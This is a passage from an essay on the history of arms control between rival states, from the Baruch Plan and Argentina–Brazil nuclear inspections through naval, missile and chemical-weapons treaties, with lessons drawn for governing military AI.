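Letting only the authority run uranium plants would have simplified inspection considerably. Inspectors would not have to find out what a state intended to do with its uranium, because any plant outside the authority's control would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The consultants also wanted to spread the authority's plants among many countries. If a state seized the plants on its own soil, the others would have a clear warning and plants of their own to turn to. In effect, the consultants tried to guarantee other states a long time to respond instead of relying on a world police force.

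According to *International control*, a history from the US government's OSTI, the consultants said nothing about punishment because they did not want to imply that they distrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch thought punishment was central. He estimated that a state that seized a plant might build a bomb within a year, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He insisted that no great power should be able to use its UN Security Council veto to protect itself. He also wanted to try individual violators on the principles the Allies were then applying at Nuremberg.

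Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan of his own. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, compare the three proposals, whose main differences were these:

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous nuclear work | The authority runs all of it, including mines | The authority runs the dangerous plants, and private firms keep more of the mining | States keep their own plants but promise not to make weapons |
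| American bombs | Given up late in a series of stages | Given up once controls and penalties are in place | Destroyed within three months |
| Punishment | Not specified | Swift penalties with no veto | Each state's own laws, and the Security Council with the veto |

Each government was asking the other to go first. Under the American plans, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to a survey of raw materials while the United States kept its bombs and went on making them. In their chapter on the transition, the consultants openly assured American readers that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed partway through. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that the United States was asking them to give up both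 before it decided whether to continue.

Gromyko's plan reversed the imbalance. The United States would have destroyed all its bombs with no way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was building any. Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, wrote in a telegram of 26 June (published as *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*) that the proposal was disingenuous and obscured the basic issue of inspection. In the commission, the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, listed earlier bans that had failed. According to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, he said, for example, that all the major states had continued their research and built up large stocks after the 1925 protocol against gas and germ warfare.

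At the end of July Gromyko told the commission's control committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. According to the Ashburton Guardian's *Atomic Energy Control* (1946), he argued that no inspection could guarantee peace and that the only guarantee was cooperation among the nations. He may have been right that inspection could not guarantee peace, but he spoke for a government that had been building a bomb as fast as it could since August 1945. Smith and his colleagues in Washington could not see inside that programme, and an appeal to cooperation gave them no way to tell whether a partner was honest.

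The two sides' stated positions moved closer that autumn. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, according to cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. By December Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) described the veto over punishments as the only major point still dividing the commission.

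On 30 December 1946, ten members voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Since the plan needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, the abstentions were enough to block it. The talks continued, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

The veto was probably a poor reason for failure. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council did. Punishing the Soviet Union would have been possible but dangerous with or without a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think Baruch had boasted so much about the issue to the American public that he could no longer compromise on it.

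They think several causes would each have been enough to produce the failure. Stalin wanted his own bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Stalin also did not want foreigners inspecting his country, and inspectors might well have revealed targets for an American attack. Coe and Vaynman find this problem throughout the history of arms control. American generals thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe against a much larger Soviet army. By mid-1946 each side was negotiating largely for propaganda.

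Both also had a reason to wait, as in Fearon's account of states that hold out for better terms. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for many years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, doubted that the Soviet Union could extract enough uranium from its poor ores. Stalin expected to catch up, and the Soviet Union did so when it tested its first bomb in August 1949. The world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

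Some historians are less sure that nothing could have worked. Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Others have doubted that the offer was sincere, and Shane Maddock suggests that it might have been an obvious propaganda ploy. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr had urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviets about the bomb before anyone used it, but nobody can know whether that would have increased trust or only sped up the Soviet programme. Zaidi and Dafoe admit that their work is limited by how little historians have been able to learn about the Soviet side.

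After this failure, while the American atomic monopoly lasted, a number of generals and writers argued for a preventive war, the kind we would expect from Powell's commitment problem. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. Even Bertrand Russell, who later signed the 1955 manifesto, called for the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. If a great power refuses to join a common authority meant to abolish war, the authority can be imposed on it only by war or the threat of war.

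### Argentina and Brazil

In the 1970s Argentina and Brazil both seemed to be moving toward nuclear weapons. Both were ruled by generals and had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they thought unfair to states without nuclear weapons. Each also had reason to watch the other's nuclear industry. In 1975 Brazil ordered reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology, from West Germany. In 1978 Argentina began building a secret plant at Pilcaniyeu in Patagonia to enrich uranium, which can be used for either reactor fuel or a bomb. The Brazilian armed forces started secret nuclear projects at about the same time.

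Argentina and Brazil quarrelled most heatedly over water. Brazil and Paraguay were building the huge Itaipu dam on the Paraná river, upstream of Argentina. Argentina wanted to build its own dam with Paraguay and feared what Brazil might do with control of the flow. The three countries settled the dispute in October 1979 with an agreement on water levels. Argentina had nearly gone to war with Chile the previous December and had good reason to want a quieter border with Brazil, its larger neighbour.

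Seven months later, in May 1980, President João Figueiredo of Brazil visited Buenos Aires and signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. The two countries agreed to trade materials and equipment for their civilian programmes, but neither opened its secret plants. Both resented US efforts to keep sensitive technology from them. During the Falklands War of 1982, Brazil looked after Argentina's diplomatic interests in London.

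After that, each country's president told the other about nuclear advances before announcing them. Argentina's president wrote to Figueiredo before Argentina announced in November 1983 that it could enrich uranium. Brazil gave Argentina the same notice before announcing in 1987 that it could too. By then civilians governed both countries. Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney had met at the border in November 1985 and signed a joint declaration that their nuclear programmes were peaceful. In July 1987 Alfonsín took Sarney to see Pilcaniyeu, and the following April Sarney took Alfonsín to the Brazilian navy's enrichment centre at Aramar.

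These visits were not inspections, because the host chose what the visiting president saw. Argentine officials had proposed mutual inspections in the mid-1980s, but Brazil had declined. In 1986 a Brazilian newspaper reported that the armed forces had dug deep shafts at an air base in the Amazon, apparently for a nuclear test. The report could easily have ended the process, but Alfonsín continued it.

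The next two presidents, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, introduced formal inspection. Collor publicly closed the test site in September 1990. In July 1991 the two governments renounced even nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes and set up the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), under which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. That December the two governments also signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects alongside ABACC. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

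So inspection mostly followed trust. The dam agreement came twelve years before inspections began, and the first nuclear agreement came eleven years before. Leaders built trust by making small disclosures, each of which gave away a secret the other side could have used, and by responding in kind. Jervis recommended splitting a large bargain into small ones for this reason. Once in place, inspections could continue when the presidents changed, which friendship between presidents could not. Menem and Collor belonged to different parties from the leaders who had started the visits, and Congress removed Collor in 1992 without any effect on the inspectors.

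Historians give different reasons for the reconciliation. The generals began it, which weakens the popular explanation that democracy was responsible. Civilian presidents certainly had a motive to continue it, though, because cooperation with the neighbour helped them control their own armed forces. The political scientist Etel Solingen puts more weight on economics, since leaders who wanted foreign trade and investment had to avoid alarming Washington. This fits the timing of the last steps, which Menem and Collor took while they were opening their economies and founding the Mercosur trade bloc. Both countries were also deep in debt and could hardly pay for an arms race.

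It is also doubtful that Argentina and Brazil were in much of a race. Rodrigo Mallea, Matias Spektor and Nicholas Wheeler brought together retired diplomats, officers and scientists from both countries for an oral history, *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (2015). Many denied that their governments had been racing to build a bomb or had lived in fear of the other country's. People who took part in a secret programme have reasons to remember it as harmless, and the shafts in the Amazon suggest that some Brazilian officers did want a bomb. Still, if the witnesses are broadly right, the two countries mainly gave up the option of building one.

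Argentina and Brazil can both still enrich uranium, and Brazil is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. In 2004 Brazil refused to let international inspectors see its centrifuges in full, saying it had to protect commercial secrets. This caused no panic in Argentina. The machinery had alarmed Argentine officers in the 1970s, but it was less frightening once they no longer expected to fight Brazil. The case therefore supports the claim that weapons programmes follow from conflict. But it took a real settlement, and because each country was the other's main rival, neither had to keep arming against a third state that had not joined the peace.

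### Advantages that states would have to give up

Argentina and Brazil could open their nuclear programmes to each other step by step because neither was far ahead. Each had a secret enrichment programme and no bomb, so each could show the other roughly as much as it would see in return. No such exchange was possible in 1946, when only the Americans had bombs and the Soviets' only advantage was secrecy. Whichever side gave up its advantage first would have had to rely on the other's good faith. The Concert of Europe and the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 avoided this problem because the Concert did not require states to disarm and the Pact required only that they sign it.

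Military AI falls somewhere between these cases. The United States leads China but has no monopoly. The disputes are harder to settle than a quarrel over water levels. Lascurettes, who wants the United States to defer to other great powers on secondary matters, lists Taiwan among the issues on which primary US interests might have to come first. There is also less time. Argentina and Brazil took twelve years to get from the dam agreement to inspections, far longer than a pause in AI development could last in Gan's main example.

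Zaidi and Dafoe list other reasons an authority like Baruch's would be harder to set up for AI. Private firms lead the work, the technology is already in use all over the world, and its military value may have no upper limit, whereas extra bombs add little once a state can retaliate after any attack. But they also think today's great powers know more about each other than Truman's and Stalin's governments did, and have less reason to see every gain by a rival as their own loss.

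Baruch also wanted his authority to lead the world in nuclear research, because he thought only the best-informed body could recognise a secret weapons project. By the same reasoning, an authority over superintelligence would itself hold the most dangerous system. Under Baruch's plan, atomic plants scattered across many countries would have given every state a fallback if the authority failed. It is hard to see an equivalent for a system that could overpower every state.

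*The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about AI by Signore Galilei, concludes that partial and targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The nuclear record after 1946 supports this conclusion. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957, owns no uranium mines, runs no reactors for its members, and cannot punish anyone. Argentina and Brazil opened all their plants to its inspectors only after they had agreed to open them to each other.

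## Case histories of arms limits between rivals

Argentina and Brazil let each other's inspectors in once they no longer expected to fight. Other governments have limited their weapons while still planning for war with each other, as the United States and Japan did in 1922 and the United States and the Soviet Union did from 1972. The limits did not end either rivalry, and nearly all have lapsed, but some held for decades. Rivals have found some weapons much easier to limit than others.

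### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could hardly afford. In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by listing the ships he wanted all three navies to scrap. The Washington Naval Treaty, which they signed with France and Italy in February 1922, set these limits in tons:

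| | Battleships and battlecruisers | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

With a few exceptions, the five powers also agreed to build no battleships for ten years, and none above 35,000 tons after that.

Japan had wanted seven tons for every ten American ones. American codebreakers were reading its delegation's telegrams and knew it would settle for six, so Hughes held out for that. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, treats this ratio as an example of states using arms control to gain an advantage. But in return, the United States promised Japan not to fortify the Philippines or Guam any further, and Britain made the same promise about Hong Kong. Without strong bases nearby, the American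 fleet would have struggled to attack Japan. The bargain therefore moved the Pacific towards the safer side of Jervis's table, where defence has the advantage.

The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, who model arms control as a tradeoff between catching cheats and revealing secrets to inspectors, explain that none were needed because battleships took years to build, usually in the open. Spies could find them, and rivals had time to respond. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships. Spies could not detect a small excess in tonnage, and Japan did build cruisers heavier than it declared, but the Admiralty considered such violations marginal.

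For over a decade the powers spent less on large warships, but they put more effort into whatever the Washington treaty left open. The treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so navies built many cruisers of the maximum size, including the fifteen that the US Senate approved just after the Kellogg–Briand Pact. The United States, Britain and Japan had to agree on totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines in a further treaty at London in 1930. The Washington treaty also let navies finish some half-built capital ships as aircraft carriers. Two of Japan's, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor, by which time carriers mattered more than battleships. Governments that limit one military use of AI should expect effort to shift to other uses in the same way.

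Japanese officers resented the ratio, and politicians who defended it were in danger. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi in November 1930, soon after he pushed the London treaty through. Naval officers killed another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, in 1932. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

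By then Japanese designers were already working on the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons. American intelligence underestimated the size of its guns for most of the Pacific war, so the Admiralty may have been too confident that spies would notice any large excess. Japan never tested this under the treaty, because it did not start building the ship until 1937. The treaty's notice period had given Japan's rivals two years' warning.

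### Armies and aircraft

The same governments discussed limiting armies and air forces at repeated conferences but never agreed on any limits. According to Coe and Vaynman, the main difficulty was that a country could quickly turn civilian resources into military ones. Factories that made airliners could make bombers. Conscription let a country expand its army fast, and conscripts would supply the French air force with mechanics from every trade. British officials complained of "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation".

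Inspectors could have dealt with this. Allied officials had supervised Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles and distinguished its civil aircraft from military ones, and both Britain and France thought the system had worked. But Britain would not accept inspections at home. It had promised at Locarno in 1925 to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared inspectors would show France that the promise was empty. The United States worried about what Japanese inspectors might learn of its defences in the Philippines.

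Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the powers could also have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military. Spies could easily have checked such a ban, but no government would have given up cars and lorries for it. Limiting civilian AI to restrain armies would require the same kind of sacrifice, and its size would depend on how much of the civilian technology a treaty had to restrict.

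### Missile silos

In January 1967 President Lyndon Johnson wrote secretly to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. Johnson was under pressure to build defences against Soviet missiles and more missiles to get through any Soviet defences. If the United States did so, he wrote, the Soviet Union would feel compelled to do the same, and both would spend colossal sums without becoming much safer. Perkovich's *No Losers* dates the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) from this letter.

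The talks led to two agreements, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow in May 1972:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for long-range missiles on land | 1,054 | about 1,600 |
| Launchers on submarines | 710 | 950 |
| Sites for defence against missiles | 2 | 2 |

The SALT I Interim Agreement froze the number of US and Soviet missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty had no end date and limited each country to 100 interceptor missiles at each defence site. In 1974 the two countries agreed to keep only one site each. They limited defences because each side deterred the other by being able to retaliate after an attack, and a good missile defence might have let one side strike first and then block the other's weakened retaliation.

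The United States and the Soviet Union relied mainly on satellites to verify SALT I. Coe and Vaynman compare SALT I with failed 1964 talks on a similar freeze. They conclude that better satellites made agreement possible by letting each side count the other's silos without sending inspectors. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them. A joint commission discussed complaints.

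The agreements limited weapons that could be observed by satellite. Satellite images did not reveal how many warheads a missile carried, and SALT I did not limit that number. The United States had begun putting several warheads on individual missiles in 1970, the Soviet Union followed, and both arsenals gained thousands of warheads over the next decade. Domestic politics also increased arms spending. Perkovich quotes Senator Stuart Symington, a former air force secretary, who complained in 1972 that the administration was using the talks to push Congress into buying more arms.

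Both governments complied fairly well with the launcher limits and kept observing them after their five-year term ended. They then observed the limits in SALT II, which the US Senate never approved, until the United States exceeded those in 1986. But the Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the borders where the treaty allowed such radars. American satellites spotted it quickly, in 1983, but it took a change of policy in Moscow for the Soviet government to admit the violation in 1989 and then dismantle the radar.

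In 2002 the United States left the ABM Treaty to build defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran. Perkovich notes that Russia was complying at the time. Russia did not immediately build up its arsenal, and the two countries signed a treaty that year to reduce their deployed warheads. But in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons designed to get past missile defences and said they were a response to the American withdrawal.

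### Inspectors at a missile factory

The missiles that most alarmed Europeans in the 1980s could hit their targets in minutes, and they were harder to count than missiles in silos because they travelled on trucks and could move at night. When talks on banning them began, the American side proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections. Soviet officials refused because they expected the inspectors to spy. American officials then decided against their own proposal as well when they realised it would give Soviet inspectors the same access to American stealth technology and radar.

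Coe and Vaynman describe how the two sides got around this problem between 1985 and 1987. The United States asked for permanent access to only one missile factory, and devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type without revealing how permitted missiles worked. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. Both sides understood that some cheating might go undetected, and settled for enough inspection to make it unattractive.

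The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban included conventionally armed missiles, so inspectors did not have to find out what each one carried. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet, while inspectors watched.

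Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had specified. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia later deployed. Russia insisted that the missile's range was under 500 kilometres. American diplomats pressed Russia for years, but they had no factory inspections and no penalty that Russia feared enough to comply. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

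Another reason was that China had never signed and was building large numbers of such missiles. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific, Harry Harris, estimated that about 95 per cent of the missiles in China's rocket force would have broken the treaty if China had been a party. Perkovich suggests that Russia may have cheated for a similar reason, because the military balance had shifted against it since 1987. He argues that limits need adjusting as the balance changes, though he does not excuse the cheating. AI is changing much faster than missiles did, so limits on it would presumably need adjusting more often.

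### New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces was New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to Fortune (2026). Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. An inspector chose a missile and counted the covered objects on its nose. The count revealed the number of warheads but not their design.

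Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but promised to keep to the numerical limits. It then stopped sharing data on its nuclear forces (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*).

Russia seems to have largely kept its promise to stay within the New START limits, without inspectors and during a war in which the United States was arming its enemy. In its compliance report for 2024, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the US government judged that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of the year. But the government was highly confident that Russia had not exceeded the limits on any large scale, as the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*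 notes. Russia had a selfish reason to comply, because the United States could have added warheads in reply.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered the previous September to keep its limits for another year. Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) reported on the day the treaty expired that negotiators were close to a deal to keep observing them. But Donald Trump declined Putin's offer and called for a new agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, told delegates in Geneva that a treaty with only one nuclear power no longer suited a world with several, RFE/RL reported. China replied that its arsenal was too small for it to join nuclear arms talks. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have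 over 5,000 each.

Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would observe the old limits as long as the United States did, PBS reported. American officials met Russian and Chinese teams separately in Geneva that month. But by October, the newspaper Kommersant wrote in *Садитесь, тройка!* that, for the first time since the 1970s, Moscow and Washington had no arms limits, no tacit understandings and no talks about new limits.

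Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their joint statement, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The three governments promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no limits. Kang writes in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China still wants the other two to make large cuts first.

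The United States and Russia could quickly exceed the old limits. According to TWZ, a military news site, each American Minuteman III missile carries one warhead but was designed to carry three. The United States deploys about 400 of these missiles, so in principle it could add 800 warheads, more than half the New START limit, without building any new missiles. Russia can add warheads too, and Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, has warned the Senate that it might do so faster. Satellites would not show the change. A state that cannot see whether its rival has added warheads may add its own just in case.

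### Hotlines and rules at sea

Rivals have found it easier to agree on how to avoid accidents than on how to limit arms. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to transmit, translate and decode. The following June the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype line, known as the hotline. They first used it in earnest during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, when Johnson explained to Kosygin why American aircraft were moving in the Mediterranean.

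American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other, and some collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 required captains to keep clear of each other's formations and not to simulate attacks by aiming their guns at passing ships. Serious incidents became less common. Officers from both navies met regularly to review the year's complaints, and the agreement remained in force after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

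Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures. They make a rival's conduct clearer without limiting its weapons. They are easy to accept and hard to exploit, since a navy that obeys the rules at sea gives up no ships, and this is also why they have outlasted the limits. A 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war remains in force, as Kommersant notes, although every treaty that capped the two arsenals has ended. Similar measures for military AI would reduce the danger of accidents and runaway escalation without requiring either side to build less.

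### Germs and gas

The Biological Weapons Convention, which states began signing in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. It has no inspectors, but a state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. President Nixon had already renounced germ weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought they had little military use, so the United States seemed to have little to lose by signing.

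The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary governments of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Within two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that developed plague, smallpox and anthrax as weapons. The whole programme, including military laboratories, employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other governments had no right to inspect the site. The West learned the programme's true size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

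Inspections might have helped. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and although their Soviet hosts had cleaned up and lied to them, they saw equipment that convinced them the work was military. States later spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheating while exposing American biodefence work and companies' secrets. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off, which is particularly severe for biological weapons because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same vats.

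The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is much stricter. States declare their stocks and factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit weapons sites and civilian chemical plants. By 2023 the convention's members had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb its forces. It gave up some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but did not declare everything. In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that the Syrian government was responsible. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate. OPCW members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

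So inspectors can find a violation even when no one can make the treaty's own institutions punish it. The United States punished Syria outside those institutions, striking an air base in 2017 and, with Britain and France, other sites in 2018. Critics of the Baruch Plan had argued that states could act this way despite a veto. But Syria was weak, and no state would lightly bomb Russia, which, as Perkovich notes, has used chemical weapons in assassinations while belonging to the same convention.

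The ban on chemical weapons, which had inspections, still did far better than the ban on biological weapons, which had none. The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme for nearly two decades before a defector revealed its extent. Syria hid part of its chemical stock, but it lost most of its arsenal within a year, and investigators identified it as the attacker within months.

### A treaty that outsiders wanted to join

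The Montreal Protocol of 1987, an environmental agreement, dealt with cheats and outsiders better than any of these treaties. States agreed to cut and later to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Every country benefits from the ozone layer whether or not it helps protect it, so each had an incentive to leave the cuts to others.

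The negotiators changed that incentive by forbidding members to trade CFCs, and later some products containing them, with countries outside the agreement. This turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which a country does better to join if enough others do. Suppose a country saves 2 by staying outside but loses 0.05 for every member that will not trade with it. With 10 members, it loses 0.5 and is still 1.5 ahead. With more than 40, it does better to join, and each new member increases the loss for countries still outside.

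Countries could ratify the Montreal Protocol without having to start alone, because it took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, had ratified it. From 1990 richer members also paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes, and China and India joined soon afterwards. Every country in the world is now a party.

The members also had an unusually good way to detect cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that the amount of one banned chemical, CFC-11, was falling more slowly than it should have. Other scientists traced much of the new pollution to eastern China using air samples from neighbouring countries, without needing access to Chinese factories. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions dropped.

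Trade rules like the protocol's also work for some weapons. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not trade certain chemicals with countries outside it, and American chemical companies urged the Senate to approve it in 1997, partly because they feared losing sales. Miotti's proposed ban on superintelligence would use export controls against outsiders in a similar way. But a country that stayed outside a ban on a decisive weapon might gain power over all the members, and would accept a great deal of lost trade for that, whereas a country that kept its CFCs gained only cheaper refrigerators. The chemical companies had also found substitutes for CFCs by the late 1980s, but armies see no substitute for AI.

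### The case against arms control

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control is either impossible or unimportant. In his view, states want weapons because they are hostile to each other, and they will not give up weapons that matter to them while the hostility lasts. They can agree to limits once it fades, but by then they no longer need them.

Dodge (2026) updates this case in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy. She thinks American negotiators mistake talking for an improvement in relations, expect opponents to copy their restraint, and play down violations because admitting them would embarrass the leaders who signed. In her view, democracies therefore keep their promises while autocracies break theirs. She points out that the Soviet Union added thousands of warheads after SALT I, and that China has been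 expanding its arsenal rapidly after decades in which the United States tested no nuclear weapons. She recommends that a "red team" of internal critics look for these errors in every negotiation, and thinks the United States would probably be safer with no treaties than with more of the usual kind.

The germ programme and the INF missile support her claim about cheating, but her other evidence is weaker. Dodge says that Japan and Germany both built well beyond the Washington limits, but Germany was not a party to that treaty. It broke the Treaty of Versailles, which the victors had imposed on it. The Soviet warheads she cites were mostly legal, and the United States had started adding warheads first. Democracies have not been completely reliable partners either, and a rival planning ten years ahead has reason to fear withdrawal as well as cheating. Perkovich observes that Russia has tended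 to cheat, while the United States has tended to withdraw, as it did from the ABM Treaty and the nuclear agreement with Iran when the other side was complying.

Hostile states can agree on some important matters. Nixon signed the 1972 agreements in Moscow two weeks after ordering the mining of the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. One of them, the ABM Treaty, limited missile defences that both countries had begun to build. Gray could rightly object that SALT I left the important competition, in warheads, untouched, but this also shows that states can limit one part of a competition while continuing another.

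Perkovich thinks arms control and political relations can improve each other. The INF Treaty fits his view about as well as it fits Gray's. Gorbachev was already changing Soviet policy when he signed it, but the Cold War was not over, and the treaty's inspections gave each side evidence of what the other was doing.

In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. The count includes terms that victors forced on losers, so it overstates how often rivals have agreed willingly. Her main argument is that agreements become more likely when a state grows less sure of what its rival wants, often because the rival has a new leader or unrest at home.

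She identifies two ways this happens. States that trusted each other to show restraint without a treaty may "hedge" by writing one down, with light reporting. States that were certain the other would cheat may take a risk on a treaty with intensive monitoring. Some invented payoffs show the logic. If the rival is honest, suppose that informal restraint is worth 5, a treaty with reports 4.5 and a treaty with inspections 3, because monitoring is costly. If the rival cheats, they are worth −10, −5 and −2, because monitoring limits the damage. Having no restraint at all is worth 0. The expected values are then:

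| Chance that the rival would cheat | Informal restraint | Treaty with reports | Treaty with inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.3 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 50% | −2.5 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 90% | −8.5 | −4.1 | −1.5 |

A state that is 90 per cent sure its rival would cheat should keep arming. If events in the rival's capital lower that to 50 per cent, a treaty with inspections becomes worth trying, even though the state still can't be confident that its rival will comply. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers were arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate, and Soviet officials had been asking how Reagan's troubles at home affected his intentions. Vaynman thinks this uncertainty on both sides probably helped to produce the INF Treaty.

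If Vaynman is right, rivals can agree before they become friends, which answers half of Gray's objection. But she says her book does not try to show whether arms control does any good, so it does not refute his claim that the agreements are unimportant. The destruction of the INF missiles is better evidence that they matter, though a sceptic could reply that Gorbachev might have scrapped many of the missiles anyway.

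Her theory also implies that governments would do better to work out inspections in advance, so that they have terms to offer when a rival's leadership or policy begins to change. The usual advice is to build trust first, but a government that waits until it is sure of its rival's good intentions may miss the period when a closely monitored deal is possible.

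## Statistical studies of rivalry, war and treaties

To study whether arms control helps, researchers can compare hundreds of disputes, wars and promises. A single case is not enough, because nobody can observe, for example, how the 1920s would have gone without the Washington Naval Treaty.

### Rivalry, arms races and war

The appeal to cooperation assumes that states build weapons because of their conflicts. Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl tested this in *Just Part of the Game?* (2011) with data on pairs of states from 1816 to 2000. They defined an arms race as both states raising their military spending by at least 8 per cent a year for three years. Most arms races took place between established rivals, states that had treated each other as enemies through a series of confrontations. After accounting for rivalry, they found that an arms race made war more likely only if the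 rivalry was already old.

If this is right, arms races are largely a symptom of rivalry. Ending a rivalry would usually end the race too, but a treaty that stopped the race would leave much of the danger of war in place.

Other researchers think arms races are dangerous in themselves. Michael Wallace, whose strict definition Scharre borrowed, reported in 1979 that disputes between great powers nearly always led to war after an arms race and hardly ever did without one. Diehl could not reproduce Wallace's measure in 1983. He also objected that Wallace had split the world wars into many pairs of enemies and counted each pair as a separate war. Susan Sample (1997) reran the comparison with several measures and several lists of disputes. The political scientist Steven Miller (2025), who reprints these results for his students, added newer data on confrontations between rivals:

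| | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one |
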